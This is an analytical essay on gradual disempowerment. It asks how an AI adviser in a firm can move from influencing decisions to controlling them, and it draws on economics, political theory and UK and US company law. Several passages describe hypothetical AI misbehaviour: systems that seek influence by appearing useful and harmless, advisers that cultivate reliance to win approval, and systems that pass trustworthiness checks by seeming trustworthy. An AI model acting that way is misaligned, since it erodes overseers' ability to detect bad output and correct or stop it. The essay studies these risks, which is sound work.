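# When AI influence over an organisation becomes AI control, and how to tell

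## What gradual disempowerment means for a single organisation

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and judgement in many small steps, without a sudden takeover and perhaps without anyone intending it. Most writing on the subject deals with whole societies. But societies act through companies, ministries, banks and hospitals, so a loss of influence on that scale would have to happen through the ordinary decisions of these organisations. Many such organisations now consult an AI adviser, which is an AI system whose output people look at before they decide.

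### A pricing desk over two years

A hypothetical wholesaler sells 40,000 plumbing parts to builders. Its pricing manager and four analysts set prices at a Monday meeting, using a spreadsheet of costs and rivals' prices. The firm then buys an AI system that suggests a price for every part. For the first few months, the analysts write down their own prices before looking at the suggestions, and they argue about the differences. The suggestions mostly turn out well, and writing their own prices takes the analysts a day and a half, so by autumn they do it only for the two hundred best sellers, and by spring they have stopped. Two analysts leave and the firm does not replace them. The manager still signs the price list each Monday, but she now reads only the prices the system marks as unusual.

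Two years after the purchase, a large customer complains that the price of one valve has gone up three times since January. A director asks who decided that. The manager approved the increases, but she cannot say what she would have charged herself, and nobody still at the company could rebuild the price list without the system.

In its first month the AI adviser had influence, which is any effect on what the organisation does. Even a suggestion that sent an analyst back to check a cost counts. Control is the ability to settle what the organisation does even when its people would choose otherwise, though scholars refine this definition in competing ways. Drift is a move from influence towards control that nobody decided on. If the board had resolved at the outset that the system would set every price under £20, with a quarterly review and the option to stop, that would have been delegation,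 an open decision that the board can withdraw. Drift and delegation could lead to identical price lists, but under delegation somebody chose the arrangement, knows it exists and can still end it.

The story leaves open whether AI influence over the wholesaler has become control. The manager holds formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and if she changed a price tomorrow, the firm would presumably charge hers instead. But she has no price of her own to put in. Her signature would look the same whether she had judged every price on the list or merely deferred to the system, adopting the list because the system recommended it. The director therefore can't answer the question from the files.

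### The argument about whole societies

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the fullest statement of the hypothesis. Its argument is based on incentives and consists of six claims.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, and nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
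2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and also implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, explicit and implicit steering both weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that people do not want, AI will chase the reward more effectively and widen the gap.
5. The systems act on one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters what people buy and vote for, so trouble in one spreads.
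6. The process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues class as an existential catastrophe.

Implicit steering, the less familiar idea, matters most inside an organisation. A wholesaler that needs five people to set its prices has to find five who are willing. An analyst who thinks it wrong to double the price of boiler parts in a cold week can argue, stall, talk to a newspaper or resign. She has no vote on the board, and no one designed her job as a safeguard, but she can restrain the firm. When the firm does without her, it loses that restraint, and the loss doesn't appear on any organisation chart. Explicit steering remains, since builders can still buy elsewhere and shareholders can still vote, but it works less well when the firm can no longer explain its decisions to either group.

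Six years earlier, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a similar gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods and badly for other goals. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their effective control over resources. In his account, people notice and correct these distortions for a time, but the corrections eventually become too hard for unaided reasoning, and people hand them over to the same kind of optimisation. In an example that applies directly to AI advisers, investors who own ever more profitable companies want to use the money to change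 the world, but are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have done so.

The two accounts describe different mechanisms. Christiano's depends on goals that diverge from what people care about once something optimises hard for them. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions treated people decently partly because they needed them, and that this need can lapse even if every AI system does roughly what its owner asks. For the wholesaler, Christiano's worry is that pursuing margin per order, which is measurable, could erode builders' trust ten years from now, which isn't. Kulveit and colleagues' worry is that nobody on the pricing desk is in a position to object.

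### From one firm to a society

A wholesaler that cannot explain its prices is a problem for its owners. It becomes a problem for everyone only if several further conditions are also met, and any of them might not be.

The first is that the practice spreads, because rivals with fewer pricing staff have lower costs and competition gives other firms a reason to follow. More importantly, the wholesaler's customers, lenders and regulators also come to rely on AI. The builder who used to telephone and complain now has purchasing software that accepts or declines a quotation. The bank that lends to the wholesaler uses an AI adviser to read its accounts, and the competition authority uses another to sort complaints. Each had relied, without thinking about it, on people elsewhere to push back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control in these terms, as a compounding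 of local delegations that are often individually rational. Humanity has no central authority and no designed control loop, so there is no single office where the total effect would be visible.

Drift in thousands of firms is not enough to produce the society-wide scenario, because firms that drift in unrelated directions will largely check one another. A wholesaler whose prices creep up for no good reason, for example, loses builders to cheaper competitors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's past resilience to its parts failing in different ways and at different times. The society-wide scenario therefore needs correlated drift. One source of correlation is reliance on the same systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that when essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, their failures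 may stop being isolated. Christiano's argument suggests a second source, since firms that all optimise for the same few measurable quantities will drift in the same direction even if they use different AI suppliers.

The drift must also go against what people want, a premise that is easy to overlook because the word "disempowerment" seems to imply it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that deference is neither a sign of disempowerment in itself nor always a problem. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, loses nothing. The study sees danger when teams of people and AI produce work that departs from the values people working alone would have expressed, but outcompete those people because the teams are faster or more capable. Economically and culturally important work could then move away from human values gradually,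 as these teams win more contracts.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written on AI-enabled coups, challenges this premise in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems are aligned, handing decisions to them may be very good, and refusing to could be a grave mistake. He also does not see why everyone would lose, since income would go to the human owners of capital when wages vanished. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose their power, and would have strong reason to coordinate if the answer was yes. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the hypothesis either assume misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a small group of people. He guesses that a world with alignment solved and all humans disempowered is about ten times less likely than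 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson's point about ownership is weaker than it looks when applied to organisations. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has very little say in what it collects or where the money goes. A person can keep an income and an office long after they stop making the decisions. An AI system could also serve a ministry faithfully, keeping it funded and its procedures in order, and leave the minister nothing to decide. Still, Davidson is right that this needs an argument about whom the systems serve, and that the answer may well be "a few people at the top". The wholesaler's customers and staff might be affected much the same whether AI or a few people are in control, but the difference matters a great deal to an auditor, because in the second case a person who can be held responsible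 still makes the decisions.

Finally, the loss has to be one that people cannot undo. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain of causes in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, they delegate more, people lose skills through disuse and become unable to contest what the systems do, and the arrangement locks in. The early steps describe the pricing desk quite well, but the later ones claim much more. Losing skills makes the systems harder to contest, but the paper treats it as making them impossible to contest, a further claim that needs its own evidence. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a stronger reason why the loss could be permanent. He said that once people have delegated the world's work to billions of AI systems, they have no other options left, and the collective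 system they have built could also stop them from reversing course. That reason applies only at a scale far beyond today's organisations. A firm of ordinary size can still switch its adviser off, though it would lose something by doing so.

### Drift with and without a push

Nothing in the wholesaler's story requires the AI system to want anything. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a similar case with driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later she follows the route turn by turn and couldn't work it out alone. Her goals are the same, but she has lost the habit of overruling the directions. In this version of drift, the causes lie with the people and their circumstances: checking takes time, the system has a good record, and analysts have left. Switching to another supplier's system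 would therefore make no difference.

In the other version, the system gains from being relied on, and its behaviour contributes to the drift. This can happen without malice or even a plan. Oberman shows mathematically that an adviser rewarded for approval at each exchange can do better by cultivating reliance, if the relationship lasts long enough for the added approval to outweigh any lost while building that reliance. The messages that build reliance may recommend what the person would have done anyway, so checking each recommendation for bad advice can find nothing wrong.

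The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a more alarming form. Training searches over many possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because good performance is an effective way to gain influence. Christiano suggests that such systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless, and might give reasonable policy recommendations so that more people consult them. He says he does not know how often training would produce them. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and only a narrow range of goals matches what its designers intended. But training modifies systems step by step, and it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

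Readers often confuse the two versions. In a later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that one way people avoid his argument is to treat it as Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems. The distinction matters when investigating an organisation. If the organisation drifts into relying on an AI adviser without the adviser seeking it, the adviser is a reasonable source of information about its own use, and the remedy is to change how people work with it. If the system gains from reliance, its explanations and its good conduct under examination are weaker evidence. Christiano warns that testing whether a system seems trustworthy favours the systems that are best at seeming so. A board that does not know which version it faces should plan for a system that gains from reliance, since the precautions (evidence that does not pass through the system,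 people who can work without it) also help against unintended drift.

### Would people let it happen?

All of this assumes that people go along. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they would not. He examines Kulveit and colleagues together with a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He charges both with technological determinism because their feedback loops only make matters worse and they treat people as onlookers, while the history of technology is full of people who interpreted what was happening to them, organised and fought. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 with rules on AI among their demands.

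Jedlička describes other mechanisms that could change the course of gradual disempowerment. Early choices constrain later ones, as a British statute of 1846 did for the width of railway tracks. The United States, the European Union and China regulate AI so differently that he expects it to spread at different speeds, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction of a global loss of influence. People who feel that a machine is taking away a freedom may resist to get it back, though others will grow attached to the machine and defend it. He also coins the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of transformative AI, before the technology itself arrives. Such a break could redirect or stop the technology.

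The history of monarchy partly supports him, although it at first looks like a model of gradual disempowerment. The British crown kept its titles while losing its power, but this happened more through open conflict than through inattention. Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne in the process.

Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues considered unrest and assumed that a security apparatus strengthened by AI would hold off a revolution, but he finds their treatment too thin. A better reply to him is that people may not see what there is to resist. Weavers could see the looms, but the wholesaler's drift involved no announcement or mass redundancy, and the manager who was losing authority signed every list herself. Christiano anticipated this difficulty, warning that there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, that popular pushes for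 reform may be poorly aimed, and that a state that slows down sharply may fall behind the others. Davidson, despite his doubts, describes how resistance could fade from within as people adopt beliefs that make sense of what they are already doing, choose AI systems that play down the losses, and treat those who warn them as attacking their status. Jedlička also grants that the direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest interrupts it, and that people could still lose control permanently.

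His critique seriously weakens the claim of a smooth, uniform slide across the whole world, and anyone who puts a probability on that outcome should lower it. It weakens the claim about organisations much less, because a society-wide backlash needs something visible to react to, and drift inside a firm can go on for years without producing anything visible. Davidson's suggestion that a slow problem can wait, because people will understand it better and respond better as it unfolds, has much the same limitation, since it depends on somebody measuring the problem.

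### What would have to be permanent

If the drift were widespread, correlated and contrary to what people want, that would be bad, but it would still fall short of a catastrophe in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues intend. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic mechanism for restoring it. People might remain alive and even prosperous. They argue that delegation alone does not establish such a loss, because people may retain decision rights that work, replacements for the systems they use, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

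The wholesaler's manager might be unable to overrule the system in practice, its contract might tie it to one supplier, and its board might have forgotten how to question it, yet the rest of the world would hardly be affected. The wholesaler could still hire someone from a rival that sets its own prices. It could also be bought, or fail and leave its customers to better-run firms. An organisation recovers by drawing on people and methods from outside itself, and when it cannot recover, others take its place. Society as a whole has no such outside help, so the loss becomes irreversible if, at the same time, no firm retains the skill, no authority can issue an order that changes what automated institutions do, and no one has time to relearn the work before the consequences arrive. Christiano's example is a military command that issues an order, finds it ignored, and then discovers that its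 emergency response depends on the same automated systems.

Lost skill by itself rarely meets that standard. People can relearn how to price valves in a few months if the firm can afford the mistakes, but they may not be able to rebuild their own view of what the prices are for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts this erosion of the capacity to set goals, as well as to achieve them, among the extreme outcomes. A population in that condition could keep all its current formal powers and find no reason to use them.

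## Deciding what counts as control

Whether the wholesaler's pricing manager is still in control depends on what counts as control. Besides the legal tests, economists, political scientists and philosophers have proposed at least five that are relevant to her case. These five require different evidence and sometimes give different answers.

### Who knows enough to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and traces real authority to information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does, and their aims aren't too far apart, she does better to approve what he proposes, which gives him real authority without any formal authority.

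Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who makes proposals. Both face several possible projects that look alike at the outset. Some of the projects would do serious harm, so a person choosing blind would rather do nothing. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and she can raise E by putting in more effort. The agent learns the same with probability e. Each decision then goes one of three ways:

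- With probability E, the principal is informed and picks the project she likes best.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed. He recommends his own favourite and she approves it, so he has real authority.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and nothing goes ahead.

The agent could also be an AI adviser. If the manager is informed about 30% of decisions and the adviser about 90%, the adviser has real authority in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of them. If staff cuts leave the manager time to inform herself about only 10%, the adviser's share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, even though neither her job description nor the adviser has changed.

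This result requires the principal and the agent to share some interests. In the simplest version of the model, the probability α that they favour the same project must be above zero. An uninformed principal who approves the agent's proposal then sometimes gets her own favourite and otherwise gets a project that does her no harm, which is better on average than doing nothing. If the agent's favourites harmed her on average, she would do better to refuse any proposal she had not studied.

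The same α determines how much she loses when the adviser has real authority. If α is 0.8 and the adviser has real authority in 81% of decisions, then in about 65% of all decisions she gets what she would have picked had she studied the matter, and in about 16% she gets something else. The 81% figure alone measures how often the adviser settles a decision, not how often that changes the result.

A better-informed adviser also gives the principal less reason to check it. Her gain from being informed herself is (1 − αe)B, where e is the probability that the adviser is informed and B is the value of her favourite project. If α is 0.8, her gain is 60% of B when the adviser is informed half the time, but only 28% when it is informed 90% of the time. Real authority therefore passes to the adviser fastest when it deserves trust. The principal in the model knows α, but the wholesaler's manager has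 only an impression of it, formed in the months when her analysts still wrote down their own prices.

One part of the theory applies poorly to software. Aghion and Tirole argue that a boss's inattention can help, because a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder at finding good projects. A pricing system works through all 40,000 parts whether or not anybody reads the results. The wholesaler saves on salaries but gets no extra initiative in return for losing control.

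To apply this test, an investigator has to find out whether the person with the right to decide had a view of her own, which her signature doesn't show. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefits from the decisions, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and noting who in the organisation gets courted. They warn that the count misleads when a subordinate holds back proposals he expects to be rejected. An AI adviser that its supplier had tuned on past approvals could also be overruled rarely, because it had learned which proposals get approved.

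### What different advice would have changed

Another approach is to test whether people would have acted differently without the influence, regardless of what they knew. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known version in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He defined the power of one person, A, over another, B, by how far A can make B act differently from how B would have acted without A. By this definition, a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway, but a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route does.

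Dahl turned this into a measure, M, which is the probability that B does something when A acts minus the probability that B does it when A does not. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one, the appeal has an M of 0.3. M is zero when A's action makes no difference, and negative when it backfires. Dahl confined his definition to relations among people. Applying it to software stretches that definition, but M doesn't depend on what A intended, which makes the extension easier. A similar measure, the influence coefficient (ε), is the fraction of decisions in which people act as the AI adviser directs and not as they would have done alone.

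An adviser's recommendation can be compared with no recommendation or with the opposite one. For example, a bank's loan committee might approve 60% of borderline applications without advice, 90% when its AI adviser recommends approval, and 20% when the adviser recommends refusal. A favourable recommendation then has an M of 0.3 compared with no recommendation, and 0.7 compared with the opposite one. The second comparison is the better guide to control, because an adviser may spend years recommending what the committee would have done anyway. Its recommendations would change nothing in that time, even though the committee might have followed the opposite advice just as readily. Only varying the advice would show whether the committee would follow it either way.

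Dahl adds a practical condition, that the influence has to come before the response. In his example, the president of the imaginary XYZ Corporation announces new policies and the top officials comply at once. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to the president first. An auditor can look for the same sequence in the dates of recommendations and decisions. She should also ask which proposals the president turned down. If the head of sales brought him thirty ideas and he announced three, the president was still making many of the decisions.

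A high M is not enough to establish control. If a builder pours concrete only on dry days, a different forecast would almost always change what he does, but nobody would say the weather service controls his firm. Max Weber's older definition of power, which the website Who Rules America sets beside Dahl's, requires the chance to realise one's own will "even against the resistance of others". That is closer to what people mean by control, but it is hard to apply to drift because the wholesaler's manager never resists, so nobody learns what would happen if she did.

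### Who draws up the options

Studies of who wins an argument miss the arguments that never take place. In the 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a second face of power, keeping questions from coming up for decision. In the 1970s the political theorist Steven Lukes added a third, shaping what people want, which may leave them with no grievance to raise.

Both faces matter for AI advisers, since much of their work happens before anyone decides. Suppose a buying team needs a new supplier of copper pipe. Its AI adviser reviews sixty firms and presents three, in alphabetical order and with no recommendation. The team argues for two hours and votes. By the test of real authority the team decided, since its members studied all three firms and knew which they preferred, but the adviser had already rejected the other fifty-seven. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in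 *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, describe the same kind of influence in research groups, where whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence people see can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. They count human approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else.

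Dahl's measure can detect this kind of power if the investigator changes which three firms the team sees. That might change the result completely, even if reordering the original three changes nothing. The investigator therefore needs the discarded options and the rule that discarded them, and few organisations keep either. The wholesaler's manager is in a similar position. She reads only the prices that the system marks as unusual, so she may never see one that rises by 2% a month.

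The third face of power is harder to observe. If a hospital's managers come to care mostly about the figures on a dashboard that an AI system compiles, they will be content with decisions that improve those figures. Saying that the system has misled them requires some idea of what they ought to want, and people have long disagreed about that. One modest standard is the organisation's own earlier aims. An auditor can compare the aims in current board papers with those written before the system arrived, and ask the board to explain the differences. A difference doesn't by itself show that the system has misled anyone, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

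### Power that nobody uses

All the tests so far concern what happened, or would have happened, in a particular decision. The philosopher Philip Pettit looks instead at standing arrangements. He argues that freedom is non-domination, so a person is unfree if someone else could interfere in her choices at will and unchecked, even if he never does. On this view, a slave whose kindly master lets her do as she likes all her life is still unfree, because he could withdraw his permission at any time.

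Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* calls power "the modal concept of politics", meaning that it concerns what could happen as well as what does. An investigator would therefore ask who could stop an AI adviser, whether they could do it without the adviser's cooperation, how long it would take, and whether anyone has tried. She could not answer these questions from a perfect record of good advice, and would learn more from contracts, access permissions and drills than from a year of decisions.

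Pettit's test was made for people, who have wills to impose. It is not obvious that a pricing model has a will, but its supplier does. If the supplier alters the model and the wholesaler charges the new prices without noticing, the supplier has the sort of power Pettit describes, whether or not the model has a will. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) makes the related argument that AI agents acting on a company's behalf leave office politics in place but move the main point of leverage to whoever sets the agents' objectives and permissions. Shariff is an independent researcher, and his method for measuring the gap between documented and practised authority is still untested, but his advice to look for the person who controls the system is sound.

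The test's drawback is that it can make almost any dependence look sinister. An accountant could empty the firm's bank account, but most people don't call that domination because a second signature, an annual audit and the criminal law act as checks. In practice, the answer depends on how good those checks are.

### Who sets the goals and can correct course

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* focuses on what the people who might lose control can still do. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. An organisation in control meets four conditions. It can set goals and change them. It has a working loop in which it senses what is going on, decides, and intervenes. It has enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in its surroundings, which the paper, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, calls requisite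 variety. The goals of its parts are sufficiently in line with its own.

Under this definition an organisation can leave many detailed decisions to others and remain in control. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. A delivery company can control whether its parcels arrive on time even though the driver decides when to change gear. An organisation may have control with respect to one goal but not another, even where one goal serves the other. Leaving details to others can also help an organisation keep control. The paper cites the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which tighter control in one place tends to reduce control elsewhere, and gives the example of knowledge workers whose managers restrict them so closely that they can't find the best solution.

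Under this definition, people can also lose control without anyone gaining it, a possibility the other tests tend to obscure. Asking "who is in charge, the people or the machine?" also overlooks it, by assuming that somebody is. For example, a firm whose AI adviser floods it with contradictory forecasts may become unable to direct its own affairs, even though the adviser isn't directing them either.

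An investigator would check whether the board has changed any goal since the adviser arrived, whether the adviser's work changed to match, and whether the board learns about results from a source other than the adviser. She would also separate what the organisation could do from what it will do. The paper illustrates this distinction with a heating system that is powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard but whose settings never let it run at full strength. A firm is in much the same position if it has two experienced buyers who could overrule the adviser but a rule that they mustn't slow down orders.

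*Reframing AI Loss of Control* leaves the meaning of "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. That is reasonable in a general theory, but it is the weak point of the test, because a board can pass by having low standards.

### The patient who always follows a good doctor

Any test of control has to account for a patient who has seen the same doctor for twenty years and taken all his advice. She knows no medicine, and would have taken different tablets if he had prescribed them. In the first model's terms, he has had real authority over her treatment almost every time, and Dahl's M is close to one. Yet it would be odd to say that she has lost control of her health. She chose him and could leave. When he offered an operation that might have prolonged her life but would have ended her career as a violinist, she told him which mattered more to her, and he planned her treatment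 accordingly. Following his advice is her own policy, and a sensible one, because she would do worse by herself.

If her case counts as lost control, so does nearly every use of expertise. A charity that always takes its solicitor's advice would be under the solicitor's control, and an airline under its engineers'. The word "control" would no longer identify cases worth worrying about. This definition would also give organisations a reason to reject good advice. A hospital board that wanted to prove its independence could overrule a sound AI adviser in every tenth case, and patients would suffer. On this view, good advice and competent people should produce a high rate of agreement.

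Much of the objection is right, and it is strongest when we compare the first patient with a second. The second patient has also followed her doctor's advice for twenty years, but ten years ago he began taking money from a drug company, and since then he has prescribed its products whether or not they suit her. The two women have behaved identically year by year, but a useful test should distinguish between their cases.

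Counting how often each doctor had real authority gives the same number for both. The difference is in α, the overlap of interests, which can't be inferred from who was informed. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a superior knows enough to overrule but chooses not to, because the matter is minor or because she wants to encourage initiative. That distinction would show that a patient who happened to be a nurse wasn't under her doctor's control. It can't show the same for most people with good doctors, because they follow advice without knowing enough to overrule it.

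Changing the advice works a little better as a test if the new advice is worse. Both patients would accept a different brand of tablet, so a harmless change doesn't distinguish them. If the first would object to a tenfold dose, or to a third month of treatment that was plainly making her ill, and the second would not, then the first is responding to the quality of the advice and the second only to its source. But the test can miss a corrupt doctor's influence, because a layperson can catch only gross errors and the doctor doesn't need to make any.

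Someone who can see what each doctor left out can tell the women's cases apart by looking at options and preferences. The second doctor never mentioned the cheaper drug. But good doctors also leave things out, and they change what their patients want, for instance by persuading them to fear cigarettes. So anyone using this test first has to judge what is in the patients' interests.

Under non-domination, a patient is free of her doctor's control if she has a check on him that does not depend on his goodwill, whichever of the two doctors she has. If both patients can get a second opinion and a regulator strikes off corrupt doctors, neither is dominated, although the second is being cheated for now. If neither has any recourse, both are dominated, even the one whose doctor is entirely good. This standard is useful for planning because a good doctor can become corrupt, as the second did when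 he took the money, though some readers will find it perverse to say that the first patient is dominated.

The control-loop test comes closest to the ordinary judgement. Both women set the goal of staying well, but only the first achieves it reliably, so the second has lost control of that goal. How soon she can find out depends on what the drug fails to do. If it fails to lower her blood pressure, a home monitor will show this within weeks, but a failure to prevent a stroke may take fifteen years to show.

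The example of the good doctor is also reassuring largely because of its setting. Medical schools train doctors, a licensing body oversees them, pharmacists query odd prescriptions, and the patient can see another doctor. If the same patient were on an island with one physician and no boat, it would be less clear that she had kept control, however kind he was. An organisation that cites this example to defend its reliance on an AI adviser should be able to name the equivalent safeguards it has. Another product built on the same underlying model would be a poor substitute for a second doctor.

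So the objection defeats any test that treats following advice as control, but not tests based on whether people could find out that the advice had gone bad and then stop following it.

### Four arrangements compared

The differences are easier to see when the facts are fixed. Consider four versions of the wholesaler.

In one case, the manager charges every price a sound adviser suggests. The directors track margins and lost customers in the firm's own accounts, and they could switch to another supplier within a month. In the second, the adviser only draws up a shortlist of three pipe makers from sixty, and the buying team chooses. In the third, the board has resolved that the system will set all prices under £20, reviews the results each quarter, and keeps two people who can set prices by hand. In the last, the minutes contain the same resolution, but the two people have left, the warehouse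 software accepts prices only from the system, and the system produces the only reports on its own performance.

| Test | Sound adviser, always followed | Adviser that drafts the options | Delegation the board can end | Delegation the board can no longer end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real authority: who was informed? | AI | People, for the choice among three | AI day to day, the board at reviews | AI |
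| Changed advice: would the decision have differed? | Yes, so AI | Yes, but only a changed shortlist shows it | Yes, so AI | Yes, so AI |
| Agenda and preferences: who framed the choice? | People, if they see the alternatives | AI | People, since the board chose the scope | Unclear, since nobody can reopen the question |
| Non-domination: could anyone stop it? | People | People, if they can call for all sixty | People | AI or its supplier |
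| Goals and correction: can people steer? | People | People, if they would notice a missing option | People | No longer people, and perhaps not the AI either |

Changing the advice gives the same result for both delegations, because prices follow the system's output in each. Real authority barely distinguishes them either. Non-domination and the control-loop test do detect the difference, which is the one a regulator would most want to know about. They also find that the firm following a sound adviser is not under AI control. But they miss the shortlist case, because a team that is free to demand all sixty names passes both tests even if nobody has ever thought to ask.

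No single test is enough, but the tests can be used in sequence. Changed advice and real authority show which decisions the adviser's output settles, and examining the shortlist extends the search to choices that people seem to make for themselves. The last test, for each decision found this way, is whether people could detect bad output and reverse it without the adviser's help. If they couldn't, the adviser has control; otherwise it has influence, perhaps a great deal of it.

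### A boundary for each kind of decision

The measure of real authority has no threshold between 63% and 81% at which advice becomes control. Dahl's M is also continuous. The ability to reverse is a matter of degree too, although it looks binary, because ending the arrangement can be more or less difficult for a board.

Aghion and Tirole describe a halfway arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can step in afterwards at a cost. The principal does so only when the stake exceeds that cost. Suppose it would cost the wholesaler £50,000 to take a class of prices back from the system. The board will let a £5,000 mistake stand and reverse one that costs £500,000. If lost staff and a new contract raise the cost of reversal to £600,000, the board will let both stand. Its right to intervene is unchanged in the minutes, but in effect it can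 no longer end the delegation unless more than £600,000 is at stake.

For any one kind of decision, therefore, the boundary between influence and control is a range, from mistakes that people would certainly correct to mistakes they would have to put up with. That range differs between kinds of decision, so the same adviser may control a firm's price for washers while only influencing its choice of a new warehouse.

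We can't add these up into one score for the organisation, for a reason Dahl explains. He could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought nobody could say which had more power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of behaviour affected, the number of people, and the change in probability on a single scale. A claim that an AI system controls 40% of a ministry has the same defect. People can check and act on a more specific finding, such as that the system decides which benefit claims go to a fraud investigator and that nobody outside the system would notice if it chose badly.

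A hospital can fix a bad staff rota the following week, but it can't undo an amputation. Zheng and colleagues accept broad delegation for routine and reversible actions and want stronger authorisation for those that are costly, risky or hard to undo. An investigator can use the same distinction to decide which test to rely on. If people can easily reverse a decision, it matters little who was informed when they made it, as long as somebody is watching the results. The only protection against a bad decision that can't be reversed is a person who knew enough beforehand to refuse it.

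## How the law separates advisers from controllers

Courts sometimes have to decide whether an adviser was really in charge, often after a company fails and the person who ran it turns out to have held no office there. Judges and regulators now face a similar question about credit scores and algorithms. Company law and data protection law answer the question differently, but both rely on evidence that an auditor could also collect about an AI adviser.

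### Directors who are accustomed to act

Under section 251 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person on whose directions or instructions a company's directors are "accustomed to act". Giving professional advice that the directors follow does not by itself make someone a shadow director. Similar exceptions cover ministers and people exercising statutory functions.

The test is therefore whether the directors habitually follow someone's directions. The Court of Appeal explained how to apply it in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (2000), usually spelt *Deverell*, a case about disqualifying unfit directors. *The Deverell case*, a commentary by the corporate services firm Vistra, reports that the trial judge had looked for a board that "cast itself in a subservient role". Lord Justice Morritt thought this added a requirement that Parliament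 had not written. In his view, real influence over even some of the company's affairs is enough. Advice can count as a direction, because both guide the person who receives them. In most cases it is enough to prove the communication and its consequence, whatever either side believed it was doing.

Morritt added two points that matter for any board with an AI adviser. If directors usually follow someone's advice, it doesn't matter that they use their own judgement when he gives none. They also don't have to follow the advice mechanically to count as accustomed to act on his directions. A board could meet that test even if it discussed every recommendation for an hour before adopting it.

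Witney, in an academic study of shadow directors' duties, considers the definition of a shadow director quite hard to meet, because a company's directors must act on what they are told, not merely ask for it. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), the High Court required that all the directors, or at least a consistent majority, habitually act this way. Despite the name, a shadow director's influence may be concealed, open or a mixture of the two, as Lord Justice Robert Walker observed in *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999).

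A person can become a shadow director gradually, without being appointed. According to *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Gary Fielding & Ors (2005)*, a summary of a High Court case by the barristers at Maitland Chambers, when a board becomes accustomed to someone's instructions over time, transactions between him and the company from before that point remain valid. A judge may therefore have to work out roughly when advice became control. Board minutes don't record the change, so the judge can infer it only from a series of decisions.

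### Power that exists on paper, and reliance that the law protects

Rule 405 under the US Securities Act of 1933 defines control as the power, direct or indirect, to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. The holder doesn't have to use that power. An investor with 60% of the votes controls a company even if he has never attended a meeting, whereas in England he would not become a shadow director until the board was accustomed to following his instructions. Conversely, a consultant whose advice the board always takes does not have control under Rule 405 if the board could dismiss him tomorrow and he has no other power over the company. An investigator applying the American test would therefore examine contracts and voting rights before the board's decisions.

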